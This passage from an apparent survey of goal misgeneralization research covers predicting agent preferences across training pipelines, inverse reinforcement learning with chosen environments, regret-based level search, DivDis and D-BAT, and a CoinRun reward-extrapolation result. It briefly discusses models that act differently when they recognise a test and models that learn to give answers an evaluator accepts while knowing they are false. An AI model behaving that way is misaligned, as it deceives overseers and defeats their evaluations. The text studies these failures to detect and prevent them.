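| Training pipeline | Predicted value of a blue cross | Predicted chance of reaching it when it is the only object |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.57 | 64% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | −0.79 | 31% |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.18 | 55% |

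Training on the red diamond raises the value of the red cross about halfway to its target before the second stage begins. The second stage therefore adds less value to the cross shape, so a blue cross, which has only its shape in common with the red cross, gains less value.

### How accurate the predictions are

Brown and Young mainly scored their predictions by KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones, so lower scores are better. They compared their method with versions of it that ignore the order of the stages or use only the last stage, and with a baseline that gives every outcome the same probability.

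| Method | Pipelines held out from fitting | Two-stage pipelines, after fitting only to one-stage ones |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The method predicts unseen pipelines almost as well as those used to fit it, where its KL divergence was 0.151. For 87.71% of pairs in the fitted pipelines, again excluding near-ties, it correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. This figure falls to 79.03% when episodes that ended at neither object are excluded. Brown and Young do not give these percentages for held-out pipelines, but the small change in KL divergence suggests that they would be similar.

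### What remains from earlier training

Preferences from the first stage often lasted through the second. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. This explains why predictions based only on the last stage do so much worse.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature but taught it less about the new one. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but valued the cross shape much less than an agent that had trained only on a red cross. Reversing the order could therefore change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young found that order had no strong effect when the goals shared no feature. Across all the pipelines, order explains only a small part of the variation, since the version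 of their method that ignores order does almost as well.

The study's main weakness is that Brown and Young trained only one agent per pipeline. They argue that the many similar pipelines partly make up for the missing repeats. This argument is reasonable for averages, but less so for comparing two individual agents, which might differ because of their seeds. The method also cannot predict outliers like Agent-439, because it gives the same prediction for every agent with the same pipeline.

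### When "prefers colour" is too coarse

"The agent prefers colour" accurately summarises what happened in Maze II, but it poorly predicts what similar agents will do elsewhere. It implies that they would also prefer a yellow gem to a green line, whereas many of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained preferred the green line.

Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. This does not directly contradict Maze II, because they used a different network and larger images, while the objects in the biggest Maze II levels were only a few pixels wide. Results also varied within their study. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

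Changing the line from red to green showed that the description was wrong, which more levels or more agents in the original test would not have done. Brown and Young could test every pair because their objects combined only four colours and six shapes. Most environments allow far too many variations to test them all, so a tester has to choose among them.

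## Choosing environments that tell goals apart: what can be proved

Most work in inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour in one fixed environment, as *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes. Amin and Singh instead let the observer design a series of environments and watch the same agent in each. They prove that if the agent acts optimally, a small number of well-chosen environments reveals its reward function, except for its scale, which doesn't affect behaviour.

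In their set-up, an environment consists of d states, some actions, and the probability that each action takes the agent from one state to another. The agent receives a reward R(s) whenever it arrives at state s, and a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its value, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The observer knows the environment and sees the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every state. An earlier theorem by Ng and Russell states that a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

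(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

P_π holds the transition probabilities under the agent's policy, and P_a those under action a. For each state, the expression compares following the policy with taking action a once and then returning to the policy. The observer keeps every reward function that satisfies these inequalities in all the environments so far. A new environment adds inequalities, so it can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

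### A grid of nine squares

Suppose an agent moves on a three-by-three grid, with square y in the top left corner and square x in the top right. At each step it can move to a neighbouring square or stay where it is. The observer knows that x gives a reward of 10 per step, that y gives 0, 3, 4, 6 or 9, and that the other squares give nothing. The discount factor is 0.8. The agent starts on y, and the observer sees only the path it takes, a more limited view that Amin and Singh also consider.

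An agent on y can stay and collect y's reward from the next step on, or walk n steps to x and collect 10 from then on. It stays if y pays more than 10 × 0.8^(n−1). By adding walls, the observer can make the walk longer:

| Layout | Steps from y to x | Agent stays if y pays more than | Values of y for which it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No walls | 2 | 8.0 | 9 |
| Wall to the right of y | 4 | 5.1 | 6, 9 |
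| Same wall, extended down one square | 6 | 3.3 | 4, 6, 9 |
| Winding route through all nine squares | 8 | 2.1 | 3, 4, 6, 9 |

Suppose the true reward at y is 4. With one wall, the agent leaves y, which rules out 6 and 9. With the longer wall, it stays, which rules out 0 and 3, so 4 is the only remaining candidate.

Amin and Singh's selection rule would also begin with one of these two layouts. For each available environment, it considers every response that the remaining reward functions allow and finds the one that would rule out the fewest. It then picks the environment for which this worst case is best:

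next E = argmax over E of min over (R, π) of [Vol(K) − Vol(K ∩ K(E, π))].

K is the set of reward functions that still fit, K(E, π) is the set that would fit policy π in environment E, and Vol measures a set's size. The minimum is taken over every R in K and every policy that is optimal for R. In the small grid, Vol counts candidates, and the agent's path from y replaces the full policy. The open grid and the winding route are each guaranteed to remove at least one candidate, while each of the other two layouts is guaranteed to remove at least two.

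If the reward at y could be 1 or 2, no arrangement of walls in this grid can tell the two values apart, because no route from y to x is longer than eight steps. An observer who can also change what actions do can offer the agent a gamble, such as an action that moves it permanently to x with probability 0.15 and otherwise permanently to a square with no reward. The gamble's average reward is 1.5 per step, so the agent takes it if the reward at y is 1 and declines it if the reward is 2.

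### How many environments it takes

Amin and Singh use such gambles to identify the whole reward function. They first pair up the states and, in a single environment, let the agent choose between the two states in each pair. Each round halves the number of states that could be the best, and a similar search finds the worst. In every other state, they then let the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. By adjusting the odds after each answer, they narrow down every state's reward at once. The number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error on a scale from 0 to 1. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, they need about 21 environments (seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to adjust the odds).

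Few experimenters have this much control, so Amin and Singh also prove a bound for an observer who must choose from a fixed set of environments. Let OPT_n be the volume of reward functions that the best strategy is guaranteed to remove with n environments. Their selection rule removes at least OPT_n − ε after n ln(OPT_n/ε) environments. It therefore needs at most about 46 environments to come within 1% of what the best strategy guarantees with 10. The rule cannot separate two goals if no environment in the set separates them.

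They tested the rule on simulated agents in 10 × 10 mazes. One square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave 0. The error was the largest difference between the true and estimated reward on any square, averaged over 20 simulations. With a single maze, the best of many variants of a standard method had an error above 5. After 25 mazes, the selection rule reduced the error to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random ways of choosing mazes. This gap matters because an estimate that found the best square but missed the five squares worth 1 would have an error of 1. The rule achieved its result while choosing from only ten randomly generated mazes in each round.

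### Where the assumptions fail

The proof requires an optimal agent, because the observer discards a candidate after one contrary observation. If the agent whose reward for y is 4 mistakenly left y behind the longer wall, the observer would discard the true reward and keep 0 and 3. Trained networks do make mistakes, as when CoinRun agents died on the way to the coin. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a language-model agent text mazes that contained a useless key, and it picked up the key in 17% of runs. An observer who assumed optimal behaviour would conclude that the agent valued the key. Weighing probabilities, as in the Bayesian calculation for the five missed coins, is safer because one unexpected move changes the probabilities without eliminating a goal. But the observer then needs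 a model of how the agent makes mistakes.

The proof also assumes that the agent has the same goal in every environment. This is doubtful for a trained network in a situation unlike any in its training, such as when the CoinRun agent first passes through the end wall. A language model's goal can depend on its instructions, and a model that recognises a test may pursue a different goal during the test.

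Freedom to intervene is the easiest condition to meet for game agents, since their designers can rebuild the levels. A tester of language-model agents can write almost any scenario but cannot list all the states the agent might care about. The gambles also work only if the agent knows the odds and believes them. Arghal and colleagues think it unlikely that all these conditions, along with full observability, hold for language-model agents.

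### When the observer doesn't know the agent's beliefs

Amin and Singh's agent knows how each new environment works. Bellot and colleagues ask what an observer can still predict if the agent may be wrong about a new environment. They start from these premises:

- The agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world, and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility under that model.
- The agent is *grounded*, which means that its model correctly predicts the observable effects of each decision in the training environment.
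- The observer knows these effects and the utility that the agent maximises.

Suppose an intervention fixes some variable Z at the value z, and the observer wants to know whether the agent will now prefer decision d to decision d*. The training data show how both decisions work in cases where Z already had this value. For the remaining cases, the agent's model could predict anything. At worst, it predicts that d would always fail in them and d* would always succeed. If the outcome Y is either 1 (good) or 0 (bad), and the agent has no other information about the case, the smallest advantage that the agent might see in d is

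P_d(z, Y = 1) + P_d*(z, Y = 0) − 1.

If this is above zero, the observer can rule out d*. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if it is not above zero, some model that fits all the observations makes d* at least as good as d, so the observer can't rule out d*.

In their medical example, 40% of the training patients naturally have the blood pressure at which a drug will hold the new patients. The second treatment works for all of this group and the first works for half of it. The second treatment's smallest possible advantage is therefore 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so the observer can't rule out the first. With the same success rates, the observer could rule it out only if more than two thirds of training patients already had that blood pressure.

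The formula also gives a general limit for decisions that don't affect Z and that the agent makes without other information. The expression can be positive only if more than half of the training cases already have the new value. Otherwise, the observer can't rule out anything. None of the CoinRun training levels had a coin away from the right-hand end.

The next table shows how much better the medical AI might consider the second treatment than the first under various assumptions. The ranges follow from the lower limits Bellot and colleagues give in each direction.

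| What the observer knows | Possible advantage of the second treatment |
|---|---|
| The AI's model fits the training data exactly, and the drug fixes blood pressure | −0.40 to 0.80 |
| Same, but the model's probabilities may be off by 0.1 in total | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| Exact fit, but the AI pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of good outcomes as good | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| Exact fit, no drug, but 90% of a new population has this blood pressure, for unknown reasons | −0.55 to 1.00 |
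| The AI knows that the causes of blood pressure have changed, but nobody has specified how | −1.00 to 1.00 |

Every range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment in any of these cases. The last row reflects a general theorem that if the observer and the agent know only that some variables now behave differently, past behaviour can't rule out any decision, whatever the data.

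The row with the proxy is closest to goal misgeneralization. It requires an assumption about how often the proxy agrees with the intended utility. Without that assumption, the range would again run from −1 to 1. The derivation uses only the correlation in the training environment, and Bellot and colleagues state that they don't need to know what happens to it after the shift. Friedl and colleagues, however, describe the result as limited to proxies that stay correlated with the intended utility after the shift.

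Bellot and colleagues prove that these bounds tighten if the agent is grounded in several environments, including ones where experimenters have already intervened on some of the variables. A tester who wants to learn an agent's goal from a new environment should therefore first check or train the agent's understanding of how that environment works.

### Training situations in which two goals agree

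Friedl and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, training may return an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal. The first is that the training goal U and another goal, Ũ, have exactly the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in at least one other situation every optimal policy for Ũ does very badly by U. The second is that training may return any agent that acts optimally for U in the training situations. An agent that acts optimally for Ũ everywhere also acts optimally for U in those situations, so training may return it.

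A designer can remove the agreement between the goals by adding a training situation that calls for different actions, such as a maze with the cheese away from the corner. This helps only if the designer rewards the right action there. Friedl and colleagues show what happens otherwise in the case of a model that answers questions and earns reward when an evaluator judges an answer correct. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every optimal agent will give the answers that the evaluator would accept, even when it knows they are false. (This theorem holds for almost all environments in which the agent makes a single decision that affects only its own reward.)

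In their example, a model is trained on an engineer's labels for code. Suppose the designer adds code with subtle bugs that the engineer predictably misses. The data are then no longer ambiguous, but they favour the wrong goal of saying what the engineer would say. The model may have learned that goal before the change, but afterwards it must learn it if it becomes optimal. The result covers training that relies only on the model's answers, so it doesn't rule out methods that also use the model's internals.

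### Searching for levels with high regret

Where a program can compute the right reward, it can also search for the situations in which a proxy fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return that the agent gets. For a policy π, a level θ and the intended goal R,

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected discounted reward under R.

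A mouse that always runs to the top left corner has no regret if the cheese is there. If the cheese is elsewhere and the best route to it would earn 0.9, the mouse has a regret of 0.9 if it never comes across the cheese. Searching for high regret therefore leads to mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, even if nobody has thought of the corner as a possible goal.

A search for low reward would be less useful, since it would also pick mazes where walls cut off the cheese. No mouse could do better there, so regret is zero. But high regret alone doesn't prove that the agent has the wrong goal. A mouse that gets stuck on its way to the cheese also has high regret, and a tester would have to watch it to tell the difference.

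Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the search to train agents. An adversary program picks levels where the current agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them. In their idealised version, the adversary can choose any mixture of levels, and training brings the agent's worst-case regret to within ε of the lowest possible value. They prove that such an agent comes within ε of the best possible return on any mixture of levels from the same space. This is easy to show if the agent can see which level it is in, because some policy then has no regret in any level, so the trained agent's regret is at most ε in every level. Ordinary training lacks this guarantee because it can neglect levels that are rare enough.

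They compared the two approaches in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy was to go to the dish. In the third, the agent collected keys to open chests. Training levels there usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, while test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of training levels in which the proxy and the intended goal differed, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested the agents only on levels where the two differed.

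Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced goal misgeneralization in the corner and chest environments until about 10% of the levels separated the goals. In the dish environment, 1% was enough to prevent it. In the corner environment, every regret-based method avoided it at 1%, and some did so at lower shares.

The strongest method could edit levels to make similar ones, and it used the exact best return for each level, calculated by a separate program. It generalised well in all three environments at every share of informative levels above zero, including 1 in 100,000. The weakest method could only replay levels it had already drawn, and it estimated each level's best return from the highest the agent had achieved there so far. It did better than ordinary training in most cases, but failed when informative levels were very rare.

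Estimating the best return caused the clearest failure. In levels with many keys and few chests, the agent seldom got a high return by chance, so the estimate was too low. This made the regret look small in the levels that mattered. As a result, the level-editing method with estimated returns did worse than ordinary training in the chest environment.

The search also depends on which levels it can reach. When no training level separated the goals and the edits could not create one that did, the methods had no such level to find. When the edits could move the cheese away from the corner, the level-editing method prevented misgeneralization even though none of the original training levels separated the goals.

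Above all, the method needs a program that computes the intended reward correctly in the levels it finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and note that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual levels. In a maze, checking whether the mouse has reached the cheese is easy. But suppose a faulty sensor registers cheese whenever the mouse reaches the corner, and nowhere else. A corner-seeking mouse would then have no measured regret in any level, so the search would never expose it.

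The same problem would affect a search for tests of a code-writing language model if an engineer's verdict were the reward. A model that had learned to predict the engineer's verdict would have no measured regret on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. To expose it, the tester would need another way to find those bugs, such as running the code on inputs that trigger them.

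## Diversify and Disambiguate: training several heads that disagree

DivDis, short for "Diversify and Disambiguate", trains several heads that all fit the training labels but disagree on other inputs, then uses a few extra labels to pick one head. Lee and colleagues designed it for classifiers whose training labels fit more than one rule, as with the cows on grass and camels on sand. A person has to supply the extra labels, but doesn't have to think of the competing rules in advance. Unlike a search for high-regret levels, DivDis doesn't need a program that computes the intended reward.

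### Training the heads

DivDis uses labeled *source* data and unlabeled *target* data. The source labels fit several rules. The target data come from the setting where the classifier will be used, and must include some inputs for which the rules give different labels, such as cows on sand and camels on grass.

All the heads share one network, which turns an image into a list of features. Each head f_i turns those features into a probability for each label. At every training step, the program draws a batch of source images and a batch of target images and computes three quantities.

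The classification loss, L_xent(f_i), is the usual cross-entropy on the source images. It is low when head i gives the correct labels a high probability, so minimizing it for every head keeps them all in the near-optimal set.

The disagreement penalty is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, ŷ_i and ŷ_j, on the target images:

L_MI(f_i, f_j) = D_KL( p(ŷ_i, ŷ_j) ‖ p(ŷ_i) p(ŷ_j) ).

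Here p(ŷ_i, ŷ_j) is how often each combination of predictions occurs, and p(ŷ_i) p(ŷ_j) is how often it would occur if the two heads' predictions were independent. D_KL is the KL divergence between these two distributions. The penalty is zero when knowing one head's prediction doesn't help guess the other's.

A regulariser, L_reg(f_i) = D_KL( p(ŷ_i) ‖ p(y) ), penalises a head when the share of target images it assigns to each label differs from the share the designer expects, p(y). Without it, a head could label the source images correctly and label every target image "cow". This useless head would incur no disagreement penalty, because a constant prediction has no mutual information with another head's predictions.

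The full objective adds these up over all heads and all pairs of heads:

Σ_i L_xent(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i L_reg(f_i).

The designer sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂, and training adjusts the shared network and the heads together to lower the total loss. Each step takes about twice as much compute as in ordinary training, because the network processes two batches.

Lee and colleagues plotted the training of two heads on a simple task. For about the first 100 steps, both heads learned much the same rule as ordinary training would produce. After that, the penalty made them diverge until they used different features.

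### Why an exact opposite is not a new rule

A simpler penalty would penalize the heads for giving the same answer to any target image. A head could satisfy it by reversing the other head's answers, but it would then depend on exactly the same features and would not offer a new interpretation of the labels.

Mutual information excludes this solution. Suppose that two rules each label half of the target images "cow", and that they agree on a share r of the images. Both output "cow" on r/2 of the images and both output "camel" on another r/2, while each of the two kinds of disagreement covers (1 − r)/2. If the rules were unrelated, all four combinations would cover a quarter of the images. The penalty is therefore

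I(r) = r ln(2r) + (1 − r) ln(2(1 − r)).

| Share of target images on which the rules agree (r) | Penalty in nats |
|---|---|
| 0 (exact opposites) | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 |
| 1 (identical rules) | 0.69 |

Exact opposites and identical rules both receive the largest possible penalty, ln 2, because in either case one rule's output completely determines the other's.

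In the cow example, the animal rule and the background rule also agree on half of the images if the target data contain equal numbers of the four combinations of animal and background. They agree on the familiar combinations, cows on grass and camels on sand, and disagree on cows on sand and camels on grass. Heads that fit the source labels will usually agree on the familiar half too, so the penalty can reach zero only if the heads disagree on all the unfamiliar images.

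Other rules fit the source labels as well. A classifier could output "cow" if the picture contains a cow or grass, or only if it contains both. The same calculation for these rules gives:

| Pair of rules | Share on which they agree | Penalty in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Animal; background | 0.5 | 0 |
| Animal; "cow or grass" | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| "Cow or grass"; "cow and grass" | 0.5 | 0.08 |

Among pairs of these four rules, only the pair of animal and background avoids the penalty. The regulariser also penalises the two mixed rules if the designer expects as many cows as camels, because one labels three quarters of the target images "cow" and the other labels one quarter. DivDis therefore favours rules that depend on a single feature. That helps if the intended rule is one of these, but an ordinarily trained model may follow a mixed rule that neither head has learned, much as Shah and colleagues'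 shield-collecting agent had a mixed goal.

### Choosing a head

Lee and colleagues describe three ways to choose between the trained heads. Their default is to rank the target images by how far apart the heads' predictions are,

Σ_{i≠j} |f_i(x) − f_j(x)|,

ask a person to label the top few, and keep the head that gets the most right. With two heads and two possible labels, exactly one head is right about each disputed image. If the better head is right about 90% of them, a single label selects it with probability 0.9, and a majority of five labels with probability 0.99.

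The person can also label target images at random, even before training starts. This wastes labels on images where the heads agree. Lee and colleagues prove that

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

random labels are enough to find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. With two heads whose error rates differ by 0.4, 55 labels give 95% confidence. Twenty heads would need 84 labels. But if the error rates of two heads differ by only 0.1, the number rises to 877, so the gap between the heads matters far more than how many there are.

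The bound is conservative. In one experiment, on a task called MNIST-CIFAR, a single label was enough when the program chose the image, and 32 were enough when it drew images at random. Each image in this task combines a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. In training, every 0 appeared with a car and every 1 with a truck.

The third option needs no target labels. For each head, a person looks at a map of the image regions that most affect its prediction. On a training image from MNIST-CIFAR, both heads gave the same label, but one map highlighted the digit and the other the vehicle. Someone who knows that the label should describe the vehicle can choose the head whose map highlights it. This method would probably work less well if the two features were the colour and shape of a single object, since both occupy the same pixels.

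Whichever option the designer uses, someone has to know the intended answer. If an engineer labels the disputed examples and misses the subtle bugs, as in Friedl and colleagues' example, the procedure will keep the head that predicts the engineer's verdict.

### Results when the labels fit two rules perfectly

To make existing datasets fully ambiguous, Lee and colleagues removed every training example that told the two rules apart. One dataset, Waterbirds, shows water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. They removed the 240 of its 4,795 training images that had a bird on the "wrong" background. The main score is *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background, so a model that perfectly classified backgrounds instead of birds would score 0%.

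With two heads and 16 labels, DivDis scored 82.4%. An ensemble of two networks, trained separately without a disagreement penalty, scored 34.8%. Using the extra labels to choose between two such networks raised the score only to 36.0%, so the labels alone don't explain DivDis's higher score. They help only if one of the candidates has learned the intended rule.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy on all the modified datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The standard methods are ordinary training and two techniques that give more weight to difficult examples or groups.

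| Dataset | What the label should describe | What also matched it in training | Best of three standard methods | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Kind of bird | Background | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA | Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA | Attractive | Smiling | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA | Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | Heavy make-up | Big lips | 49.3% | 73.5% |
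| MultiNLI | Relation between the sentences | Negation words such as "never" | 40.5% | 71.5% |

On MNIST-CIFAR, where the label should follow the vehicle, the standard methods did no better than guessing, while DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy.

These comparisons favour DivDis, because the standard methods do not use the unlabelled target data and have no mismatched training examples to weight more heavily. Lee and colleagues expected these methods to fail. In a fairer comparison, other methods also used labelled target examples. On Waterbirds and one of the CelebA tasks, DivDis with four such labels did better than two methods that trained further on 128.

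DivDis can lose its advantage when some training examples separate the rules. On the original CelebA task, which keeps its mismatched examples, DivDis reached 55.0% worst-group accuracy, while one of the reweighting methods reached 81.1% when tuned on the worst group.

Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on an ambiguity that arose naturally. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a drain, which doctors insert to treat it, so a classifier may learn to look for the drain. They measured how often a classifier ranks a diseased image above a healthy one. For diseased images without a drain, DivDis raised this rate from 0.717 to 0.737, a much smaller gain than in the constructed datasets. To get this gain, they chose unlabelled images so that half showed a drain, which they could do only because they already suspected that a classifier might rely on the drain.

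### The mix of unlabelled images

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, examined how much these results depend on the unlabelled data. They compared DivDis with D-BAT, a rival method from Pagliardini and colleagues. D-BAT trains one network in the ordinary way, then trains a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on the target data. For two labels, 0 and 1, its penalty for each target image is

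−ln( p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign to each label. If each network gives its preferred label a probability of 0.99, an image costs 3.92 when they agree and 0.02 when they disagree. D-BAT's penalty is therefore smallest at r = 0, where the DivDis penalty is largest.

Benoit and colleagues worked out the consequences for points on a square. The labelled points fill the upper left and lower right quarters, so the rules "right of centre" and "below centre" both fit them. Suppose the intended rule is "right of centre" but the first classifier has learned "below centre". The second classifier may use any straight line through the centre. To compare the penalties fairly, Benoit and colleagues used a version of DivDis that also trains the classifiers one after the other.

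| Share of unlabelled points on which the two rules agree | Second rule from D-BAT | Second rule from DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Right of centre" | A diagonal between the two rules |
| 0.5 | "Above centre" | "Right of centre" |

Each method finds the intended rule in one row and misses it in the other. At r = 0, the second DivDis rule has to agree with the first on half of the points, which produces a diagonal that is right on only 75% of the whole square. Its angle from the horizontal is

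90° − arctan( (1 − 2r) / (1 − r) ),

so it turns from 45° at r = 0 to 56° at r = 0.25 and reaches the correct 90° only at r = 0.5. At r = 0.5, D-BAT returns the exact opposite of the first rule. Half of the unlabelled points now resemble the labelled ones, and the penalty for agreeing on them outweighs the loss from getting their labels wrong.

The pattern was the same on images. On MNIST-CIFAR, D-BAT did best at r = 0 and DivDis at r = 0.5, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other values of r. Changing the weight of the penalty did not recover the lost accuracy. The difference was much smaller on a CelebA task. The sequential version of DivDis scored 84.8% at r = 0 and 86.1% at r = 0.5, while D-BAT scored 84.6% and 82.8%. Both fell to about 74% at r = 1, where no unlabelled image separates the two rules.

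A developer who doesn't know the proxy cannot easily measure r, because r is the share of target data on which the proxy and the intended rule agree. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating r and mixing the two penalties accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable r. Either approach would be easier for a suspected proxy, such as the chest drain, than for one nobody has thought of.

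Data from actual use may also contain few examples that separate the candidate goals. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, a post from the company Aligned AI, introduced a dataset for this problem. Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" across it. The word matches the face in all the labelled images but not in some of the unlabelled ones. An algorithm must produce two classifiers, one for faces and one for words. Two copies of the word classifier would already average 75% accuracy, since they would get every word right and half of the faces.

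DivDis tended to work best when word and face conflicted in about half of the unlabelled images, as Benoit and colleagues' analysis predicts. Aligned AI's unpublished method scored 92.5% when only 10% of the images conflicted (r = 0.9). At r = 0.9, the animal and background rules would have a DivDis penalty of 0.37 nats, which the heads could lower by mislabelling some familiar images.

One commenter on the post thought the benchmark resembled a clustering problem. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups, recognise two from the labelled data, and form the two classifiers by assigning the remaining groups in the two possible ways. This is a fair description of the dataset, which contains exactly two features and four clear groups. A good score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method would find competing goals in messier data.

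### Which network, and how many heads

Training heads to disagree does not by itself make one of them learn the intended rule. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for some target sets of n images, there are 2n − 1 labellings that are each no better than guessing, and any two of them agree on at most half of the images. With four images, for example, there are seven such labellings. Each gets at most two images right, and any two agree on at most two. DivDis works when the network's inductive bias makes the intended rule easier to learn than these arbitrary labellings.

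The choice of network therefore matters a great deal. On fully ambiguous Waterbirds, Benoit and colleagues got their best DivDis result, 70.5%, with a ResNet-50 image network that had first been trained to classify ImageNet photographs. (They used a different copy of Waterbirds than Lee and colleagues did and switched off the random alterations to training images.) Without that earlier training, the same network scored 25.0%. A vision transformer, a different type of network, scored 22.7% after training on the same photographs, although it was the best choice for DivDis on another dataset, Office-Home.

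A further experiment with D-BAT changed only the unlabelled images and kept the labelled data fixed. With one set of unlabelled images, a simple network reached 89.2% accuracy and a ResNet reached 56.7%. With the other set, the simple network reached 55.4% and the ResNet 77.0%. A developer therefore can't choose a network first and assume that it will suit any unlabelled data.

Heads that miss the intended rule can still learn a different one. Benoit and colleagues trained DivDis on everyday photographs without pretraining, and its best head was only 57.3% accurate. They then used that head's labels to train two new networks, which agreed on 81% of unseen images. Networks trained on the intended labels agreed on 83%, and networks trained on partly random labels agreed on 63%. The head had evidently learned some regular rule, though not the intended one. Such a head might still be useful to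 someone who wants to know which goals the data permit, if they can work out what rule it learned.

Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from using more than two heads. On Waterbirds, with the second-best earlier training, DivDis scored 49.4% with two heads, 51.7% with three and 48.4% with five, differences well within the variation between runs. Performance got worse with many heads, such as 64. They tentatively attribute this to averaging the penalty over so many pairs of heads, which makes it hard to optimise.

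Lee and colleagues did find a benefit when the data contained four features. Each image in this test combined four small pictures, all of which matched the training label. The experimenters then checked how well the best head had learned each feature:

| Heads | Digits | House numbers | Clothing | Animals and vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
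| Best possible with this network | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Extra heads helped with house numbers, but even four heads barely learned to use the animals and vehicles. A rule that no head learns may still fit the training data.

### Testing a model that already exists

DivDis does not show which rule an existing model follows, because the heads belong to a new network with a different training objective. Ordinary training on the same labels would probably produce something like the rule that both heads shared before the penalty separated them.

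The heads could still help to test the existing model. A tester could give the model inputs on which the heads disagree and compare its answers with those of each head. This is an inference from how the method works. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Benoit and colleagues tried it, as they wanted to train a better classifier rather than diagnose an existing one.

Suppose the heads disagree about 20 photographs, ten of cows on sand and ten of camels on grass. If the model matches the background head on 18 of them, it very probably relies on the background, because a model that followed the animal rule with a 10% error rate would match that head on about two.

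If the model matches each head on ten photographs, the tester should check which ten. A model with the rule "cow or grass" would label all 20 photographs "cow", matching the animal head on every cow and the background head on every camel. A random split within both the cows and the camels would instead suggest that the model can't handle these photographs or has learned a rule that neither head has.

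D-BAT suggests a more direct version, in which the tester could keep the existing model as the first network and train a second one to fit the same labels while disagreeing with it. If this succeeds, the inputs on which the networks disagree are cases where the existing model departs from another rule that fits its training data. A person could then check which network gives the intended answers on those inputs.

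Both versions depend on the pool of unlabelled inputs. For example, ordinary CoinRun frames could not separate "go to the end wall" from "move right". Langosco and colleagues separated the two goals by letting the agent through the wall.

### Two reward functions for CoinRun

An agent's training data show which situations earned reward, so a program can look for several reward functions that fit the data, just as DivDis looks for several classifiers. Armstrong and colleagues did this in CoinRun with Aligned AI's proprietary "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation" (ACE). They believed they were the first to apply this kind of method to reinforcement learning.

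After training on the usual levels, the agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, going mainly to the right and receiving no reward. ACE compared the agent's first 50 steps in each level with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two reward functions. One gave high scores at the right-hand end of the level, and the other at the coin.

The program can then show a person one typical high-scoring image for each function and ask which is right. This answer is a single bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. For comparison, a "prudent" agent received no answer and maximised the average of the two functions. Both then played 50,000 new levels:

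| Player | Levels in which it took the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| Agent with the chosen reward | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues call this a more than fourfold improvement, because the gain over the script rose from 3.63 to 16.20 percentage points. But the agent still missed 28% of the coins. The experiment did not include an agent trained on the true reward for the same 100,000 steps, which would have shown how many of the misses were due to a lack of skill.

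The result is promising but hard to check, since it comes from one environment and from the company that owns the algorithm. It also does not show whether the method would have found the two functions if the coin had been less conspicuous. ACE did not discover what the ordinary agent had learned. Armstrong and colleagues inferred that from the agent's behaviour.

### Several readings of human preferences

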